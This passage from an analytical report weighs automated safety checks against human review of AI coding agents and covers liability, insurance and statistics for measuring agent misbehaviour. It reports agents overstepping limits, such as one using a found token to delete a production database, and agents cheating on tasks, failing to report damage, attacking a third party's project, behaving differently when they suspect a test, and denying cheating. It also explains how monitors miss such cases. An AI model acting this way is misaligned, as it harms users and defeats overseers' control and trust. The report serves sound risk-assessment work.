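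A false block causes little disruption in this system because the agent learns why the action was refused and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, a well-behaved agent would reach twenty refusals after about 235 actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions. The difference matters to a user who wants to leave the agent working overnight.

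### Whether 17% is acceptable

Anthropic argued that whether the check's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. For users who had turned off every approval prompt, it stops 83% of overeager actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. Anthropic conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for users who carefully approve each action themselves.

An example with invented costs can test this. An agent takes 10,000 actions a month, five of them dangerous. The automated check misses 17% of these, and its 40 false blocks cost $5 each, or $200 in total. Careful human review misses 5% and costs $3 per action, or $30,000. If L is the average loss from a dangerous action that gets through, the monthly costs are

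automated check: 5 × 0.17 × L + $200 = 0.85L + $200

careful review: 5 × 0.05 × L + $30,000 = 0.25L + $30,000

These are equal when L is about $49,700.

| Average loss | No check | Automated check | Careful human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,050 | $30,250 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $8,700 | $32,500 |
| $50,000 | $250,000 | $42,700 | $42,500 |
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $170,200 | $80,000 |

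Careful review is cheaper only when the average loss exceeds about $50,000. The automated check is cheaper than no check once the average loss exceeds $48. These thresholds support Anthropic's argument that whether the same 17% saves a firm money depends on the firm's circumstances.

However, the answer also depends on which alternatives the firm thinks of. It could use the first stage alone, which would let through 0.33 dangerous actions a month instead of 0.85. At $5 each, its 850 false blocks would cost $4,250. That is cheaper than using both stages once the average loss exceeds about $7,800, and cheaper than careful review until it reaches about $320,000. A firm with an average loss of $20,000 could correctly conclude that the two-stage check beats human review and still be using the wrong check. (In practice, 850 interruptions might cost more than $5 each, particularly if they annoyed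 people into turning the check off.)

The firm could also have people review whatever the automated check lets through. If the reviewers' misses were independent of the check's, adding careful review would save more than it cost once the average loss exceeded about $37,000, rather than $50,000.

Careful human review may not be a realistic alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. If a firm's reviewers did no better than those testers, paying them $30,000 would be worse than using the automated check, whatever the average loss.

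Comparing alternatives also can't show that the best one is good enough. At an average loss of $50,000, even careful review leaves a monthly cost of $42,500. If the agent saves the firm only $30,000 a month, the firm should restrict it or turn it off. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement for the check, still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, where mistakes can't reach anything important. For people who had turned off their prompts, it was arguably fairer to compare the check with isolation than with no protection, although isolation takes effort to set up and prevents some tasks.

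People also tend to give an agent more work when the check on it is convenient. In August, Anthropic reported that business users who had adopted the check were submitting about 25% more code changes, though the keenest adopters may have been more productive anyway. If a firm replaced careful review with the check, the difference in miss rates alone would raise the number of dangerous actions getting through from 0.25 a month to 0.85. If the firm also gave its agent 25% more work, the number would rise to about 1.06.

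Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with weighing expected losses against the cost of prevention, provided users review more carefully than the testers did.

### When one loss outweighs the rest

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company making software for car-rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login details. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. A count of dangerous actions would weight this the same as deleting a colleague's test files.

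An average gives it more weight, but only if the event is in the data. Take a firm whose dangerous actions cost $1,000 each in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $50 million in the remaining case. The average loss is

0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $50,000,000 ≈ $51,000

With the costs in the earlier example, careful review is slightly cheaper than the automated check. But the automated check lets through only about ten dangerous actions a year, so the firm should expect the $50 million loss about once a century. Even if the firm kept perfect records for ten years, there is a 90% chance that they would not include this loss. The firm would then calculate an average loss of $1,000 and conclude that careful review costs nearly thirty times as much as the automated check.

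Experts could estimate the chance of the disaster instead, but a tenfold change in their estimate would reverse the decision. If one dangerous action in 10,000 were disastrous, rather than one in 1,000, the average loss would be about $6,000 and the automated check would be much cheaper. A hundred events are too few to show which rate is correct.

Even a correct average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A firm can plan for ten losses of $51,000 a year, but a single loss of $50 million may bankrupt it. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate an insurance premium from the expected loss plus a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes (the tail average). For a dangerous action that always costs $51,000, the tail average is also $51,000. In the example with the rare disaster, it is about $1 million. If an insurer ignored its own costs and charged the expected loss plus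 a tenth of the tail average, the premium per dangerous action would be about $56,000 in the first case and $151,000 in the second.

The best remedy is usually to make the disaster impossible. If the firm restricted the agent's permissions so that no action could cost more than $10,000, the average loss would fall to about $1,009, and the automated check would clearly be the better choice.

Intervening at the right moments can also reduce losses. Xu and colleagues tested this on records of 1,000 real runs by coding agents. Using what the agent was doing to decide when to step in reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Insurers don't yet have a history of claims for agents, so the researchers used rules to assign a dollar value to each action, and the 72% figure depends on how realistic those values are.

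### Who pays

A firm with $10 million in assets can't lose $50 million. Its own average loss in the last example is therefore about $11,000 rather than $51,000, so it would choose the automated check. Its creditors and the people it harmed would bear the other $40 million.

A firm that considers only its own money counts only the share of the harm that it expects to pay for. If that share is a quarter, careful review saves the firm money only once the average harm reaches about $199,000, four times the earlier threshold. The law, the firm's contracts and its insurance determine the share.

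Courts and legislators have been making it harder for organisations to avoid liability by blaming the AI. Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

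In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The case concerned published text rather than an agent's actions, but a firm whose customer-service agent misstates its refund policy should probably not rely on that defence either.

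Liability remains unsettled in many cases. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for harm to consumers as still "wide open". A firm's expected losses depend largely on whether the law requires it to pay for all the harm its agent causes or only for harm caused by carelessness.

Expected-loss calculations can also be used to judge negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose the agent in the example harms only outsiders, at an average of $40,000 per event, and the firm can choose only between the automated check and careful review. Careful review would cost $29,800 a month more than the automated check and prevent an additional $24,000 of harm.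 Under Hand's rule, the firm therefore isn't negligent if it uses the automated check, and outsiders bear the remaining $34,000 of harm a month.

Under strict liability, the firm would pay the $34,000 even if it had been careful. It would still choose the automated check, since careful review would cost $40,000 in total, but it might no longer want the agent. If the agent saves $20,000 a month, it is profitable under the negligence rule but loses money under strict liability. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate harm to third parties. Negligence is inadequate in this example because it encourages the firm to run an agent that does more harm than good.

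Juries don't apply the formula so neatly. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. He advises firms to document their risk controls. A written tolerated rate could prove that managers expected harm, which may worry some of them, but a record of the precautions they considered, and why they rejected some, is also how they would show that they took reasonable care.

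Contracts often leave the adopter to bear the loss. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers commonly disclaim liability for consequential damages, the knock-on losses from a failure, such as lost business. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that when an agent causes harm, the adopter will blame the developer, and the developer will reply that the adopter set the agent up wrongly. A firm may therefore be unable to recover its losses from its supplier.

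### Exclusions and cover for agents

For years, ordinary business insurance covered many losses from AI because the policies didn't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI", and they are now ending it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wordings, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that one of them removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including systems that write code. This wording is so broad that insurers and firms may disagree about what it excludes, such as an injury to a reader of a safety manual that an employee drafted with AI.

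US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have submitted, according to Trout and colleagues. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Many of these companies have lost cover for AI. A firm that has lost cover without noticing expects its insurer to pay for losses that the firm will have to bear itself.

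Some insurers sell cover for agents. In February 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a policy for agents made by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false outputs, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to monitor a client's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Trout and colleagues say that current standalone AI policies cover at most $50 million and are expensive and often narrow.

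Ideally, an agent's premium would depend on how often it fails. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk of many claims at once, and divides by one minus the insurer's profit margin. They want insurers to use test results to estimate the probability until enough claims data exist. In the earlier example, the automated check lets through 10.2 dangerous actions a year. With an average loss of $10,000, a 15% margin and no other adjustments, the premium would be

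10.2 × $10,000 / (1 - 0.15) = $120,000

Halving the check's miss rate would halve the premium, saving the firm $60,000 a year. If the premium depended on revenue and headcount instead, the firm would save nothing until its claims record improved.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most insurers still price technology companies' professional liability cover in the second way. AIUC comes closest to the first. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices reflect how safe an agent is, and that its co-founder Rune Kvist thinks agents that pass its audit could get better terms. No insurer seems to have published a tariff that links premiums to a measured failure rate. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from wide adoption of the proposal, but other kinds of insurer already do something similar. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to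 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

Insurance Thought Leadership objects that a measured error rate is a poor basis for a contract because it changes with the test, the tester, the model version and the business context. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether clients have the controls they claim. Both objections are good reasons not to base a premium on one score from the supplier. They are weaker against repeated tests of the client's own system by an independent auditor, which Trout and colleagues recommend.

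One faulty model can also harm many of an insurer's clients at once. Suppose each client loses $10,000 in a normal year, but in one year in a hundred a bad update costs every client $1 million. The average annual loss is only $19,900 per client, but in the bad year the insurer must find $1 million for each of them, and signing up more clients doesn't spread the risk. Trout and colleagues think insurers can currently manage this risk by excluding failures of the underlying model. Adopters should check for such an exclusion before buying, because it would remove cover for the failures they can do least about.

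### Harm to people outside the firm

In the calculations so far, a dollar saved by the firm offsets a dollar lost by an outsider. With an average harm of $40,000, using the automated check instead of careful review saves the firm $29,800 a month and costs outsiders $24,000. The net gain is $5,800, but the outsiders didn't agree to the exchange and receive none of the savings. Someone whose money an agent has sent to the wrong account could fairly object that the firm had no right to accept that risk for them.

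The firm can meet this objection by compensating the outsiders, but only if the harm is financial and the firm actually pays; being able to pay is not enough. If it pays them $24,000, they are no worse off and it still keeps $5,800. But some victims never learn that an agent was responsible, and few people will sue over $50, so a firm that costs a thousand people $50 each may never pay any of them. Money can't make up for a death or make leaked medical records private again. If the firm's insurance excludes AI and its own funds run out, even a victim who wins in court may get nothing.

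Another reply is that people often consent to risks. A customer may prefer to get an immediate answer from an agent that is sometimes wrong than to wait until next week for a person. That is real consent if the customer knows about the agent and can choose a person instead, but a sentence deep in the terms of service hardly counts. Customers also can't consent on behalf of people with no relationship to the firm, such as the software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive.

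The firm seems to have a weaker case than drivers do for putting people at risk without their consent. Its defenders might answer that nobody can get consent from everyone they endanger, and that requiring it would ban driving. But most people benefit from road transport, every driver has to follow the same public rules, and most countries require drivers to carry insurance for the people they injure. Agents so far have few such rules, and the firm may keep most of the benefit.

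A firm therefore shouldn't ignore harm merely because it is unlikely to have to pay for it, but the objection doesn't require a tolerated rate of zero, which would rule out almost any activity. HSE made its upper limit ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and a firm could likewise set a lower tolerated rate for actions that affect outsiders. It should also make sure that it can pay for the harm it expects to cause, and withhold from its agents any powers that could cause harm no payment would repair. If the firm that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm counted all of it, careful review would become worthwhile at about $50,000 instead of about $199,000.

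## Measuring whether an agent meets the limit

To check whether it meets the limit, an organisation can run the agent many times and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. This works well when failures are common. At the low rates most organisations would want, a test will often end with no failures, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without misbehaving. If p is the probability of misbehaviour in one trial, the probability of n clean trials is (1 - p)^n. Statisticians conventionally ask how high p could be before a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

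(1 - p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3

When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without misbehaving, the 95% upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without misbehaviour, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The true rate may be far below the bound, but an agent with a rate above it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the trials without misbehaving.

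The rule also works for time. A firm that tolerates one serious event in ten years would need thirty years without one to show that it meets its limit. If the firm instead limits its agent to one dangerous attempt in 500,000 actions, as in the earlier example, it needs 1.5 million actions without one, which takes 18 months at a million actions a year. A supplier with 1,000 customers could collect thirty years of experience in 11 days, provided that the customers use the agent in similar ways and report what goes wrong.

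Auditors have used the same arithmetic for decades. When they check whether a company follows a control, such as having a manager approve every invoice, they set a "tolerable deviation rate", the highest rate of departures at which they would still rely on the control. If that rate is 5%, an auditor can rely on the control after checking 59 invoices and finding them all approved, because if 5% of invoices lacked approval, the chance of finding none in a sample of 59 would be just under 5% (0.95^59). If one invoice in the sample lacks approval, the auditor needs a larger sample.

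| Failures found | Trials needed to support a limit of 5% | Trials needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | about 7,800 |

A limit of 5% would be far too lax for an agent's actions, since it would allow 2,500 dangerous ones in 50,000. It makes more sense as a limit on how often a check on the agent fails. If a firm tests its filter on 59 varied examples of dangerous actions and the filter stops them all, the firm can be fairly confident that the filter misses fewer than 5% of actions like those.

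Auditors also pick their invoices at random from those the company processed that year, whereas most tests of agents use invented situations. Even a large sample with no misbehaviour may therefore reveal little about how an agent behaves in the firm's own work.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The agent would need a rate of about 1 in 30,000 to pass nine times out of ten. A firm that doesn't want to reject good agents should therefore plan a larger test and allow some failures.

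An organisation should also fix the number of trials beforehand and count every attempt. Suppose a firm tests ten agents that each misbehave in 5% of trials, and gives each one 59 trials. There is a 39% chance that at least one agent will complete all its trials without misbehaving. If the firm picks that agent and ignores the other nine, it will think it has 95% confidence that the agent's misbehaviour rate is below 5%.

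### Margins of error in published figures

Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent missed nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%, the rate used earlier to compare the check's cost with that of human review. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In that comparison, careful human review became cheaper than the check once the average loss exceeded about $50,000. That threshold would be about $24,000 if the miss rate were 30%, and about $149,000 if it were 9%.

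Anthropic explains that the sample is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the check might also be more likely to miss. Anthropic also used this set to tune the check's first stage and to compare designs, which usually makes results look better than they would on new cases. These problems could easily matter more than the margin of error.

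For 1,000 invented data leaks, the miss rate was 5.7%, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. This estimate is much more precise, but a firm mostly wants to know about the leaks its own agent would cause.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. It wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated check turned on.

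If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are similar. If an agent that resists a scenario once always resists it, the test has only 72 independent trials and the bound is about 4%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and survey statisticians have a formula for it:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m - 1) × ρ)

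Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The repeated runs in *CoworkerBench*, the simulated office test, imply a ρ of roughly 0.5. With that value, 720 attempts give about as much information as 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. Nobody can calculate ρ from the attack test because every result was the same.

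The test is decent evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about how much the automated check helps. Without the check, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. With the check, none succeeded. Even if the check made no difference, there was a one in four chance that both successes would occur in the runs without it.

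OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, with 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeding under OpenAI's own automated review. Those successes could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios. An adopter would want to know whether they did, because five known weaknesses are much easier to guard against than a small chance of failure everywhere.

### Current measurements

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One part measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has scored 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and its GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out in the same month, scored 18.6%.

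*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Many managers would worry more about that than about an agent that found a loophole in a scoring program, but both count as cheating in this test.

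The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be an accident of the test, but the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may be one. An average over scenarios doesn't show how the failures are distributed among them. An agent would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. In the first case, a firm whose work resembled the one bad scenario would have a serious problem, and other firms might have none.

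Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all the situations in which an agent might cheat, an agent that never cheated in the sample could still cheat in up to 11% of those situations.

AISI measured something similar in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find hidden data without breaking the rules of the exercise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. At this sample size, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank.

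AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because it counted cheating with an automated monitor that misses some cases. If the monitor caught 80% of the cheating and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of nearly 16%. AISI estimated how much its monitor misses using examples that people had already found, but the monitor may do worse on cheating that people also struggle to spot. Missed cases also increase the number of trials a firm needs. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, a firm needs about 6,000 trials with no detected failures, instead of 3,000, to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

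The measured rate of cheating can change by a factor of ten or more depending on how closely auditors examine the runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 security tasks and audited every run individually. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Among earlier audits of the same kind of benchmark, one found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs and another found it in 0.3% of all logs.

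Reported cheating rates differ partly because some are a share of all runs and others are a share of successful runs. In the audit by Kouremetis, models passed 41.5% of their runs but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed the other 15.4% by cheating, which is 37% of their successful runs. A firm comparing two suppliers' figures should check which kind of rate each supplier used.

### Rates from real use

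No developer seems to have published a misbehaviour rate for all real use of its agents. The available figures are either counts of misbehaviour without the amount of use they came from, or rates for sessions that someone had already selected.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints by users about misbehaving agents. An automated classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe and 17.1% as significant, meaning that recovery took real effort. The most common category is overeagerness, at 43.4%. The collection is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of misbehaviour per task, because nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident.

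Anthropic examined real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. With the automated check, 2.4% did. These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the total number of sessions. If its systems flagged one session in 1,000, 2.4% of those would be about one in 42,000 of all sessions. If they flagged one in 20, it would be about one in 830. Both estimates leave out harm in sessions that the systems didn't flag.

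The comparison between the two groups also depends on how often the systems flagged sessions in each. If they flagged checked sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, serious harm would be slightly more common with the check than without it. There is no particular reason to think they did, but an adopter can't rule it out from the published figures.

An organisation can count blocked actions more easily than it can measure harm. Gusto, an American payroll company, told Anthropic that the check had refused at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic describes this as evidence that the check is useful, but the refusals could also be false alarms. The check stops about 0.4% of harmless actions, so false alarms alone would produce a refusal in 10% of sessions if a typical session sent 26 actions through it. Someone would have to read a sample of the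 refused actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

### Why test rates may not carry over

People who write tests for misbehaviour choose situations where misbehaviour is tempting, since otherwise they would need enormous samples to see any. A firm therefore can't multiply a test rate by its number of tasks. A better estimate is

rate in use = rate when tempted × share of tasks that tempt

If an agent cheats in 8% of tempting situations, and one task in 50 is tempting, it cheats in 0.16% of tasks. At 500 tasks a month, that is a little under one case a month. Applying the 8% rate to all 500 tasks would give 40. The firm can estimate the share of its tasks that are tempting by checking its records for tasks where the honest route was blocked or unusually slow.

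Tasks with no honest solution seem particularly dangerous. AISI once set such a task by mistake, and the model under test was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from a service on the open internet. It did no damage, but an agent in an office will also meet tasks made impossible by a missing file or an expired password.

An agent's instructions also affect how often it misbehaves. When Kouremetis added detailed prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it rose for four of the 22 models. Some of the remaining cheating also became more worrying, shifting from looking up answers online to probing the test's own systems. An adopter that writes its own instructions for an agent is therefore using it under different conditions from those in which the supplier measured the rate.

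Changing the model invalidates the evidence more completely. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen have the same developer and appeared six days apart in Gray Swan's reports, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison described above, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date when it was published. After an upgrade, a firm should treat its number of clean trials as zero until it has repeated the test. It would be a good start to replay a few hundred of its own past tasks in an isolated copy of its systems, because they resemble its future work more closely than a supplier's scenarios do.

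Attackers change the conditions on purpose. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, but a real attacker could develop attacks against the newer models directly. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen its check, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses and were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted. However, an agent that strangers can reach also faces deliberately designed attacks in real use.

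Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 contestants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Against the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. Even at that rate, 230 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the average contestant made well over 1,000 attempts across all the models.

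Most tests also run one agent at a time, while firms increasingly run several that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

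If agents copy each other, a firm can't count each task they complete without misbehaving as an independent trial. Twenty agents that read the same notes may behave well for months and then all start taking the same shortcut. A firm that plans to use agents in teams should test them in teams and count each team as one trial.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test. AISI encountered this problem while investigating Claude Mythos 5's July attack on a public software project. To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party. When a model held back, they classified the main reason in its written reasoning.

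| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
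| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5's zero rate is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's because Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because it expected an attack to be difficult, so its rate might rise if attacking were easier or the model were more capable.

A test can overstate the danger if the model believes its surroundings are simulated, because it may then take actions it would avoid if it believed real people were involved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. A test can also understate the danger, because a model that believes it is being tested may behave unusually well.

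Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a conduct test in only 2% of its runs. Later Claude models did so much more often and also attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

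Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it suspected a test, since it may not have written the suspicion down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a conduct test in 45% of cases. The question itself may have prompted that answer, so the real share of suspicious runs could be higher or lower than 45%.

An adopter's simplest cautious assumption is that runs in which the agent recognised the test don't count. If an agent completes 3,000 clean runs but suspects a test in 90% of them, only 300 count, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it suspects a test in every run, the clean results can't show that it meets any limit.

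Mythos 5's results allow one comparison between simulated and real conditions. In AISI's original exercise, on the real internet, it took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its 43 runs (interval about 11% to 35%), compared with 60% in simulation. The simulated exercises may have been more tempting, or Mythos 5 may have taken more risks when it thought nothing was real. Either way, the simulation overstated this model's rate, but simulations may understate the rate for newer models that recognise tests, so multiplying test results by a fixed correction factor won't work.

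### What monitoring after deployment can add

Monitoring an agent at work avoids most of these problems, because the tasks are real, the agent is the current version, and there is no test for it to recognise. A firm can also read a random sample of what its agent has done, as an auditor would.

The sample has to include actions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor examines 50,000 actions in a month and flags 500. Staff read all 500 and find four dangerous ones, so the firm might report a rate of four in 50,000. Staff then read 600 of the other 49,500 actions, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the unflagged actions, or nearly 250, could still be dangerous. If only five were dangerous, staff would have to read about 22,000 unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small random sample can therefore detect a common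 problem that the monitor overlooks, but would probably miss a rare one.

A firm can estimate what a monitor misses in two cheaper ways. It can plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in its logs and count how many the monitor flags. It can also compare the monitor's findings with reports from staff and customers. If the monitor finds 20 events in a quarter, staff and customers report ten, and five are on both lists, then the monitor caught half of the reported events. It probably caught about half of all events too, so the total would be about 40. The true total is likely to be higher, because obvious events tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

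A search for incidents can miss some, as Anthropic found when it looked for its own security incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a wider search, scanning for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

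Asking an agent whether it misbehaved is an unreliable way to measure misbehaviour. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model had reasoned that its targets were simulated. Monitors that look only at actions avoid this problem, but they may lack the context to recognise a harmful action.

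Monitoring also finds many problems only after they have taken effect. A firm can tolerate this for misfiled invoices, which it can correct the next day, but late detection is of little help with a payment to a thief. A monitor's miss rate can change when the agent changes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A firm should therefore test its monitor with a new set of planted imitations after each upgrade to the agent, because a fall in alerts could mean either that the agent has improved or that the monitor is missing more problems.

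## How much human review catches

Because a person has to approve each step, many firms tolerate an agent that sometimes attempts something dangerous. The agent shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action, and the firm relies on someone to refuse the bad ones. Many firms in VentureBeat's August survey expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

The protection human review gives depends on the share of dangerous actions the reviewer refuses. If an agent attempts five dangerous actions a month, a reviewer who refuses 95% of them lets through one every four months on average, while a reviewer who refuses 14% lets through more than four a month. In the best evidence on approval prompts, the refusal rate is much closer to 14% than to 95%.

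### Why people stop checking reliable systems

When engineers automated routine work in factories and cockpits, they left people to watch for faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to this job. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't force them to pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People reviewing an AI agent's actions can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

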